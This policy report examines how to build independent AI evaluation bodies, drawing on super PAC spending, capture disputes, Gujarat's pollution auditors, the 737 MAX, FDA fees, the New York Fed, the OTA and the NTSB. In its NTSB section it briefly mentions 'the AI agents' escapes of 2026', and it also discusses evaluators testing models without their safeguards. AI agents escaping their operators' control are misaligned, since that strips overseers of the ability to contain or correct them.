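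Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer reported that by late May it had spent almost $1 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres and hundreds of thousands of dollars on Representative Rob Menendez, both Democrats, and had just endorsed another ten House Republicans.

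This spending is a useful check on what companies say about particular bills. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law while its president helped fund a campaign for lighter rules. The super PAC's advocacy arm, Build American AI, announced its support for the law only after the bill had passed. Its endorsement came too late to affect the vote, but could still help present the law as a reasonable limit for other states.

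Anthropic's $20 million is a more costly signal of support than a letter, although the sum is small for a company that raised $65 billion in May. It shows that Anthropic wants more legislators who favour safety rules, but not which rules the company will ask them to write. Those legislators may find it harder to refuse a request from a company that helped to elect them.

### "Regulatory capture" as an accusation

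In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Lee (2025) reports in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that he was deeply afraid of where AI was heading.

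The accusation rests on the theory of raising rivals' costs, and a company that wanted to exclude competitors might exaggerate the danger. But the bills Anthropic supported don't fit this theory well. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. In 2024 the company also asked California to let officials raise the threshold in SB 1047, so that it would cover fewer developers.

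The reply does not answer every version of the charge. An exemption protects a start-up only until it grows, and a company can gain more from preemption or a weak audit than from excluding small competitors. A year after Sacks complained that Anthropic wanted too much regulation, safety advocates complained that Anthropic's federal draft put the company's business interests first. Their criticism was easier to check because it concerned a specific text.

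Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official, and investors in start-ups have their own interests in avoiding regulation. Those interests do not prove him wrong, just as Anthropic's interests do not prove its warnings about AI wrong. Because both sides have interests, the motives of one side are not enough to decide the argument.

Companies can also serve their own interests by keeping rules weak or absent, which was the main fear of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, neither Anthropic's endorsements nor Leading the Future's $125 million plan is capture on its own, because neither shows that companies have repeatedly turned policy away from the public interest.

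## What happened to inspectors in other industries?

Several of the American AI bills would have developers hire and pay the private auditors who check them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their pollution auditors the same way. A randomised trial there measured how often the auditors filed false readings, and what changed when factories could no longer choose their auditors. The trial is stronger evidence than the history of any one agency because it compared similar factories under two systems at the same time.

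### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the rules were strict. The board could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

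Plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the board tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

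| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges re-measured 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

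Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges' teams to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the teams found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the teams found 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have made up readings low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

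Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges' teams found 14% there.

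Average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

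The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports therefore gave extreme polluters much more reason to clean up than plants closer to the limit.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers expected the parts to depend on each other. A plant that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays, and a well-paid auditor can keep the money and invent the readings if nobody checks them. The board approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced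 them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes.

AI auditing has almost the same conflict of interest. Like Gujarat's old system, the Great American AI Act would let companies choose their auditors and would rely mainly on the threat of losing a licence to keep those auditors careful. That threat did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

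This remedy is harder to copy for AI because two competent teams can test the same model and disagree if one is better at bringing out its abilities. With a chimney, a second team can measure the particles and compare the result with a legal limit. Gujarat's auditors knew how to take that measurement but had little reason to report it truthfully, and even an honest AI auditor could miss a danger.

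There are also only a few leading AI developers, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the trial's first year, 42 audit firms. Even an auditor assigned to AI developers at random would know that its future work depended on the same few companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as auditors of AI developers would. The Gujarat board could close a plant, but neither AISI nor CAISI can act against a developer, so more honest reports might have less effect.

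### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it, but employees on the manufacturer's payroll do part of that work for the agency. Congress mandated this delegation, and critics say it creates a conflict of interest, according to Good Morning America.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX by amending an existing certificate. The MAX was the 12th model derived from the original 737 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020). It had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157.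 In both cases, false sensor readings had triggered MCAS.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) says the committee's final report blamed production pressure, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment and conflicts of interest in delegated work, among other things. Because of delegation, the FAA did not know about some of the aircraft's features, and it tended to side with Boeing over its own experts. Democratic staff wrote the committee's preliminary findings, but AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* says federal investigators had gathered largely similar information.

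The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said the MAX "was compliant and not safe". The FAA could refuse to certify a plane, but that power was of little use against a hazard the agency did not understand. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency more control over which of their employees can act for it, and forbids companies to interfere with those employees' work. The law kept delegation because the FAA could not easily replace all the expertise those employees provide. The accident record cannot yet show whether the reform worked, since fatal design faults are rare. When a panel blew out of another MAX in flight in January 2024, the cause was missing bolts rather than a flaw in the certified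 design.

Aviation is closer to AI than pollution control is, because very few companies build large airliners and they know far more about their products than any inspector does. But AI evaluators have few technical standards to work from, while the FAA had decades of them, so AI evaluators would find it even harder to tell whether a developer had done delegated tests properly.

The MAX also shows the risk of products that companies present as new versions of old ones. The EU's code of practice waives outside evaluation for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. If the AI Office accepts a developer's word that two models are similar, it could miss a critical new feature, as the FAA did.

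### Drug fees and approval deadlines

Before 1992, taxpayers funded the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of new medicines, and drug companies complained about long waits. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge the companies and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency had to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). In 1997 Congress cut the standard deadline to 10 months, with six months for priority drugs.

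The law did speed up reviews. Median approval times for standard new drugs roughly halved between 1993 and 2001. Critics had argued from the start that fees would make the agency too dependent on the companies, but Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reported that nobody had effectively measured the law's impact on safety. Daniel Carpenter, later a co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and two Harvard colleagues measured it using the approval times of new types of drug that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004.

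They found that, once the deadlines existed, a disproportionate number of approvals came in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those two months went on to need serious safety warnings or leave the market at up to five times the rate of drugs approved earlier or after a missed deadline. One of these drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

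According to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, the FDA disputed the study and prepared a rebuttal. The study was not an experiment, but rushed reviews explain its results better than the possibility that more dangerous drugs took longer to review. If that were the reason, drugs whose reviews missed their deadlines should have caused the most trouble, and they did not. Withdrawals are so rare, however, that a few cases could change the figures.

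The study is better evidence against tight deadlines than against fees. Congress could have introduced either one without the other. Carpenter and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric Times, recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" and argued that reviews would be just as efficient.

An AI evaluator usually has weeks rather than months, so the danger of rushing is probably greater. OpenAI's proposed federal law would add to the pressure by allowing a developer to release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. A drug, by contrast, stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the review is late.

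The FDA can also learn from its mistakes, because doctors and companies report side effects for years after approval. AI evaluators have no comparable record to show whether models tested in a hurry cause more harm. Fees could also be more dangerous in AI, since a few developers would pay most of them.

### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. Its examiners can demand a bank's records and may work closely with the same bank for a long time. They have the legal access that AISI lacks, but they missed many of the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

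In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why. His report described a culture of groupthink, in which managers sought consensus and layers of vetting weakened the examiners' findings. Examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting their superiors. According to Common Dreams (2014), several people told Beim that supervisors deferred too much to banks, and one supervisor described his own experience as regulatory capture.

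Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed two years later and examined Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and said that her managers had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. It denied her account and said the reason was poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit.

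In another case, experts from across the Federal Reserve recommended a full examination of a JPMorgan unit in 2009, but the New York Fed did not carry it out, according to National Review. Trades in that unit later cost the bank $6 billion. At a 2014 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), a senator said that reports from former employees suggested a return to "business as usual".

None of this shows that the banks caused the leniency, so it does not prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. National Review argued that the Federal Reserve had too many jobs to do any of them well. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* criticised Beim for treating capture as a management problem and putting too much faith in regulators. If Heritage is right, training examiners to speak up will not help much unless their incentives also change.

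The New York Fed's record suggests that a right of access is not enough for AI evaluators if their managers discourage unwelcome findings. The risk may be greater where methods are immature, because a manager can more easily dismiss a worrying result as the product of a flawed test. The New York Fed's examination reports are confidential, but AISI publishes much of its work, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing if its findings become milder.

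### The Office of Technology Assessment

An evaluation body can also lose its funding. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to tell legislators early about the good and bad effects of new technologies. The office was part of the legislative branch, so no president could abolish it. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board and could demand documents and witnesses.

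The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports and other publications over more than two decades. By 1995 its annual budget was $21.3 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. That year a new Republican majority in Congress, which had promised to shrink government, cut off the money. The office closed, but Congress never repealed the law that created it. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending act left the money out.

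Ron Packard, the Republican who led the case in the House for closing the office, admitted that it had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Critics also complained that its reports could take 18 months or more and often appeared after Congress had decided. Some Republicans thought the office was biased, particularly after it published a report in the 1980s criticising President Reagan's planned missile shield. The physicist and former congressman Rush Holt later defended that report, saying the office had seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

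The office lost its funding despite having a statute, a balanced board and a good reputation. Because it did not inspect companies, its closure is more useful for understanding how an evaluator survives than for understanding capture by industry. Each of the main complaints about the office could also apply to an AI evaluation body.

Critics have been able to accuse CAISI of duplicating others' work since the president's order of June 2026. An AI evaluator's report can also come too late, because few people may still use the model it describes if it takes 18 months to publish. AISI has been much faster, but its funding also depends on the government of the day, and it could lose support over a finding that embarrasses a minister, even a correct one.

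### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It is a useful model for a body that finds facts and leaves regulation to others. Congress made it independent of the Transportation Department in 1974, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of that department, without the department's permission.

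The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publish its conclusions. The Transportation Department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days, although it may reject them. People suing for damages cannot use the board's reports in court, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording.

The board also relies on manufacturers and airlines to help gather facts, because they know the equipment best, but it keeps their lawyers out of the investigation and writes the analysis itself. An AI evaluator could work with developers in the same way.

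The law protects the five board members as well. They serve five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the president may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

That last protection may no longer work. In May 2025 the Trump administration removed a member, Alvin Brown, about 19 months before his term was due to end. Democracy Forward, the legal group representing him, says the administration gave no valid cause. Brown sued, and Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability* (2026) reports that he also alleges racial discrimination. The administration denies this and argues that courts cannot review such dismissals for any reason.

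On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator, despite a similar legal protection (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). PBS News reported that the court's reasoning also applies to several other agencies.

It is less clear whether the ruling extends to the NTSB. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates has executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve Bank. The NTSB could argue that it differs from agencies that enforce the law because it mainly investigates and recommends. The board was also short of members. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*,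 reported in August that one more retirement would leave it with three members unless someone filled a seat by early October.

A legal limit on dismissals may therefore offer an American AI evaluation body little protection. The NTSB's powers to demand evidence and publish do not depend on that limit, but a president who can replace its members can still influence how they use those powers.

The NTSB also benefits from usually arriving after a crash, when there is wreckage to examine and the public wants an explanation. A statute cannot give this advantage to an AI evaluator that tests models before release and has to persuade people to act on harm that has not happened yet. The NTSB's methods would transfer more easily to incidents like the AI agents' escapes of 2026, because investigators could work from records of what the agents did.

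## What mandate and safeguards would keep an evaluator independent?

The New York Fed's failures before 2008 suggest that an AI evaluation body would need more from its statute than a right of access. Companies and ministers can also influence it through its remit, reports, staff and head.

### Purpose and scope

A statute could list the risks the body must study, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or give it a general duty to look for serious harm. A list is clear but goes out of date. A general duty lasts longer, but it can spread a small staff over too many subjects and makes it easier for ministers to steer the body away from awkward ones. AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

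One compromise is to give the body a short list of severe risks it must test for and let it add others. Only the legislature could remove a risk from the list, so neither a minister nor a company could quietly get one dropped. The body would waste some effort if a listed risk turned out to be minor.

### Which models, and when

A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but goes out of date, while one based on what a model can do tracks the danger more closely. A US bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set capability thresholds, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). But someone has to test a model to learn whether it crosses such a threshold, and a developer may not want to test thoroughly.

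The law could require developers to notify the evaluator of every model above a low computing threshold and let the evaluator choose which ones to test. This would stop developers from avoiding scrutiny by calling a powerful model a small update, but it would also create paperwork about many harmless models.

Testing that starts only at release misses models that a company keeps for its own use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that companies often run these models with fewer safeguards and may let them do things that customers' models can't, such as launch training runs. They found gaps in all four legal frameworks they compared. California's law covers internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code and model weights (the numbers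 that make up a trained model), but officials could enforce its rules only once a company released the model. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as covering much internal use, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

A new statute should state explicitly whether the evaluator may test internal models. These models have no launch date and can change continuously, so testing could begin when staff first use a model for real work and then recur at fixed intervals. Outside testing of internal models is feasible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all voluntarily gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, but any of them could decline next time.

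An early start also stops a developer from waiting until days before launch to hand over a model. But evaluators would then hold secrets about products that competitors do not yet know exist, so a leak would do more damage.

### Access and documents

The EU has had detailed access rules since August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to specify what access it wants and by when. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights and everything the developer's employees can use. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

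The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do. A developer that could watch the tests might train its next model on them. But Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails to protect against testers who leak or misuse what they see. The evaluator could keep its own logs and let an outside inspector examine them after a suspected leak.

Deeper access is riskier, so the statute should match the level of access to how big an advance the model is. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change. The evaluator should choose the level, because developers would have a reason to pick the shallowest. A model can change a good deal in its last weeks before release, so the developer should have to report any changes made after testing and keep the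 tested version available for others to repeat the tests.

A power to demand documents is of little use if the evaluator does not know which documents exist. The act could require developers to submit a standard file with every model, containing their own test results and the model's known weaknesses. For the most sensitive material, a formal yes-or-no answer might be enough. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an answer is more reliable if giving a false one is an offence.

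Employees can tell an evaluator what information is missing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticises the Great American AI Act for protecting only employees who report a breach of federal law, since a developer could create a serious danger without breaking federal law. These duties would stop developers from choosing what the evaluator knows. They would also take up staff time and probably involve lawyers in more of the conversations.

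### Trade secrets and the duty to publish

The non-profit evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety work under two sets of rules on redaction. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

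METR then received much deeper access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares to an employee's. METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk.

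METR had seen far more confidential material, so the heavier redactions do not show that Anthropic interfered more. METR's right to describe what was missing was valuable, but readers still had to trust that each cut was necessary.

A statute could also appoint someone to rule on companies' claims of secrecy. When the European Commission is considering a fine, it can require a company to justify each claim, supply a public version of the document and describe every redaction. If the company fails to do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission and the company disagree about whether information is confidential, the Commission can disclose it after giving notice and reasons.

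An evaluation body could use the same procedure for its reports. The act would require it to publish its findings by a deadline and allow redactions only for real trade secrets and for details that would help someone attack a system or build a weapon. The body could delay publishing details of an unfixed flaw for a limited time. A company could appeal to a judge, but no minister could block a report for being inconvenient. That last rule matters in the United States, where the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

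Under a duty to publish, developers may say less in private if they expect their comments to appear in a report, and even a carefully edited report can give attackers ideas.

### After an adverse finding

At the least, a developer should have to answer a serious finding in writing before it releases the model, saying what it has fixed and what it has decided to accept. US officials get 90 days to answer crash investigators, which would be far too slow here. A duty to respond is a small burden and stops a developer from silently ignoring a bad result, though the developer could still release the model. The law could go further by requiring the evaluator to refer the finding to a regulator, or by blocking the release automatically. An automatic block would give the developer a strong reason to dispute the test, which would be easy to do while testing methods are immature.

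A power to stop a model needs defined grounds. The EU's July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it has preliminary evidence that the developer broke the AI Act and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage. The American order against Fable 5 had no such framework. Bullock calls the powers behind it improvised and potentially open to legal challenge, and notes that Anthropic got no due process.

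### One body or two

The law could let the same body test models and enforce the rules, or it could give enforcement to another body. Most countries with an evaluation body have so far not given it enforcement powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 11 of the 20 jurisdictions had a safety institute or equivalent, and that none of the institutes it named had enforcement powers. The EU's AI Office comes closest to combining testing and enforcement.

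A single body makes better use of scarce experts. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that too few people can evaluate general-purpose AI well for many separate organisations to each build a team. It therefore recommends one body with both expertise and regulatory authority. A separate regulator with weak technical staff might have to ask the developer to explain the evaluator's report. Findings can also fail to pass from the evaluator to the regulator, and the Ada Lovelace Institute already considers AISI disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex.

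The main argument for separating evaluation from enforcement is that companies might be less candid with an evaluator that has enforcement powers. AISI says that its close work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models and lets it support their safety decisions. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that an institute that depends on good relations may become less willing to enforce rules strictly. This is a reason to give enforcement to people who do not need the developer's goodwill.

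The evidence does not settle whether the same body should both test and enforce. AISI's record shows that an evaluator without enforcement powers can get extensive help, and the National Transportation Safety Board shows that a separate investigator can keep companies' cooperation for decades. Neither proves that a body with both roles would get less. The Gujarat trial suggests that penalties matter, but not that the evaluator should be the one to impose them. The EU could provide a better test, but its enforcement powers are still too new.

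On balance, separating the evaluator from the regulator looks safer for a country that can staff both, and the Commons committee also proposed a separate regulator. The statute would have to require the evaluator to send the regulator every serious test result, because it could otherwise withhold findings to keep a developer friendly. The statute would also have to protect what engineers volunteer in conversation. A smaller country might do better with separate teams inside one body.

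### Duties to promote AI

A government can reasonably want both economic growth and protection from dangerous models, but problems arise when one body has to deliver both. New investments and successful products are visible immediately, and ministers can take credit for them, while nobody sees the accident that a warning prevented. An official who has to promote the industry therefore always has a reason to soften a report, even if no company asks.

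CAISI has a conflict of interest because it sits inside the Commerce Department, whose mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. That might only replace one conflict with another, since the Department of War wants to use AI and the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

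A duty to support national competitiveness can also distort results. A report that a domestic model is dangerous may help foreign rivals, so the evaluator would have a reason to check it more sceptically than a report that a foreign model is weak, which is welcome at home.

A well-meant addition to the mandate can also create the conflict. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British AI testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that widening AISI's mandate to do this would need a political decision. AISI would then have a stake in the success of firms whose work it might need to criticise.

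The simplest rule is to give the evaluator no duty to promote AI and let ministers or a regulator weigh its findings against a model's benefits. The evaluator may then pay too little attention to what a delayed model could do for patients or businesses, but that is tolerable as long as the evaluator has no power to block the model.

### The head and the staff

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been an Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of the company was part of the reason. A fixed term and a public hearing before appointment would make it harder to install a loyalist or dismiss someone over a finding. The statute could also require ministers to give the legislature written reasons for any removal. However, these rules would make it slower to replace a poor head. The Supreme Court's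 June ruling on dismissals may also weaken them in the United States, so the duty to publish should belong to the body rather than its head.

The body should report to the legislature at least once a year, listing the models it tested, the access it received, the reports it delayed and any instructions from ministers. It should report refusals of access within days. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that no one is currently required to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses AISI access. Prompt reporting would make refusal embarrassing, but it could also turn a misunderstanding into a public dispute.

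Individual evaluators also need conflict-of-interest rules. The EU requires outside experts who evaluate models for it to declare their interests, and the Commission looks at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert, but the Commission decides, so they cannot simply remove a demanding one. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Former employees who still hold shares in a developer should also be barred from evaluating its competitors, because someone who owns part of Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.

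Waiting periods reduce the temptation to please a future employer. A law might bar testers for six or 12 months from joining a developer whose models they had examined. But an evaluation body needs people with recent experience of frontier models, and many of them come from developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. AISI already pays less than the private sector, and the prospect of a year's wait in such a fast-moving field may deter researchers from applying.

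An evaluator should probably pay departing staff while they wait to join a developer, and require the wait only of those who worked on that developer's models. If ten testers a year left for developers, six months' pay for each would cost as much as five full-time salaries. New recruits from a developer could work on other companies' models at first, provided they held no shares. Because there are so few developers, some tests would still lack the people who know most.

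### A refusal three weeks before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 15 working days. It offers the evaluator the version with safeguards but refuses to provide a helpful-only version, saying that someone might steal it. Without the helpful-only version, the testers can attack the safeguards but cannot measure the model's full ability. The table assumes that a formal demand would give the developer five working days to comply, and that a law with a stop power would guarantee 20 working days of testing.

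| | Voluntary agreement | Right of access | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | The evaluator negotiates | The evaluator issues a formal demand | The evaluator issues the same demand, and the launch depends on it |
| The developer gives in after five days | Ten working days of testing before launch | Ten working days of testing before launch | Twenty working days of testing, with the launch two weeks late |
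| The developer keeps refusing | It launches on time, and the public may never know | It launches on time, but the refusal becomes public and a fine may follow | It cannot launch |

Under a voluntary agreement, delay benefits the developer. AISI regained access 17 days after the White House's request became public in September 2026. A similar delay here would leave the testers four days, including weekends.

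A right of access strengthens the evaluator's position, but a fine for refusing it would probably come too late. Under the EU's rules, a developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined, which would use up the whole three weeks. Some developers would comply anyway to avoid the fine and the publicity. The evaluator could also address the worry about theft by testing on the developer's premises with temporary accounts. Even then, the testers would probably find mainly the obvious problems in so short a time, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

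A power to stop release makes the developer lose from delay, but only if the developer's refusal is enough to trigger it. If officials had to prove that the model was dangerous, as Anthropic's draft bill would require, the developer could stop them by withholding the version they needed to test. The hold should end once the testers have had their 20 days, unless a regulator finds a reason to extend it and a court agrees. Without that limit, a slow or hostile evaluator could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. Holding back a new model is less disruptive than the June order against Fable 5, because nobody depends on a new model yet.

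## Who should pay for evaluation, and who should carry it out?

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Britain gives AISI £66 million a year (about $89 million). Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year on average in outside evaluation, about twice what the two governments provide together. An evaluation body that cannot hire enough testers may get little use from a right of access, but taking a developer's money would give it a reason to please that developer.

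### What evaluation costs

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure. Obernolte's draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year, but only for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

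Obernolte also proposed lifting a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, and withdrew that amendment too. With the cap in place, CAISI could have money for specialists it is not legally allowed to hire.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts this at $161 million. If the government spread the money over three years, AISI's budget would rise by about 60%, to £106 million a year.

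Invented figures can show roughly how far such sums go. Suppose a tester costs $300,000 a year, including salary, office and equipment. Testing three versions of a model on 200 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task, takes 6,000 runs. At $50 a run, that costs $300,000 per model, or $6 million for 20 models a year. A body with $10 million would have $4 million left, enough for 13 testers. With $100 million, it could run the same tests and employ more than 300 testers.

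METR, a private non-profit evaluator, estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. CAISI's whole appropriation would pay for two of them. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though donors may pay these over several years.

The largest AI developers could probably outspend any government evaluator on safety work, though there are few public figures for what developers spend on their own. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. These investments are still plans, and building capacity is not the same as testing models.

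A government body does not have to match the developers, because it can concentrate on the most dangerous abilities and use the developers' results for the rest. But it needs enough skilled people to notice when those results are wrong, and $10 million a year looks too little for that.

### Who can withhold the money

The table compares five sources of money by who could use each one to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome report.

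| Source of money | Who can withhold it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, especially the members who write the spending bill | Every year |
| Multi-year settlement | Ministers, especially in the finance ministry | When the settlement ends, or earlier if they break their promise |
| Fee for each model tested | The developer, if it can skip the test or choose another evaluator | Before each test |
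| Levy on all large developers | The legislature, or whoever sets the rate | When the rate changes |
| Free computing or model credits | The company that provides them | Usually at any time |

An annual appropriation lets elected representatives regularly decide whether the work is worth the money. But a small evaluation body has few voters to defend it, and a company that dislikes its reports may need to persuade only a handful of legislators. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding, without repealing its statute.

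Multi-year funding gives ministers fewer chances to punish an evaluator. It also lets the evaluator offer researchers longer contracts and start studies that take more than a year. AISI's funding promise has probably helped it recruit, but the government decides whether AISI still needs the money. Multi-year funding also makes it harder to stop funding an evaluator that does poor work.

Charging AI companies fees for evaluation saves taxpayers money and brings in more revenue when there are more models to test. But an evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to please the companies it evaluates. Companies that pay may also expect quick evaluations. Congress, for example, attached review deadlines to the fees that drug companies pay the FDA.

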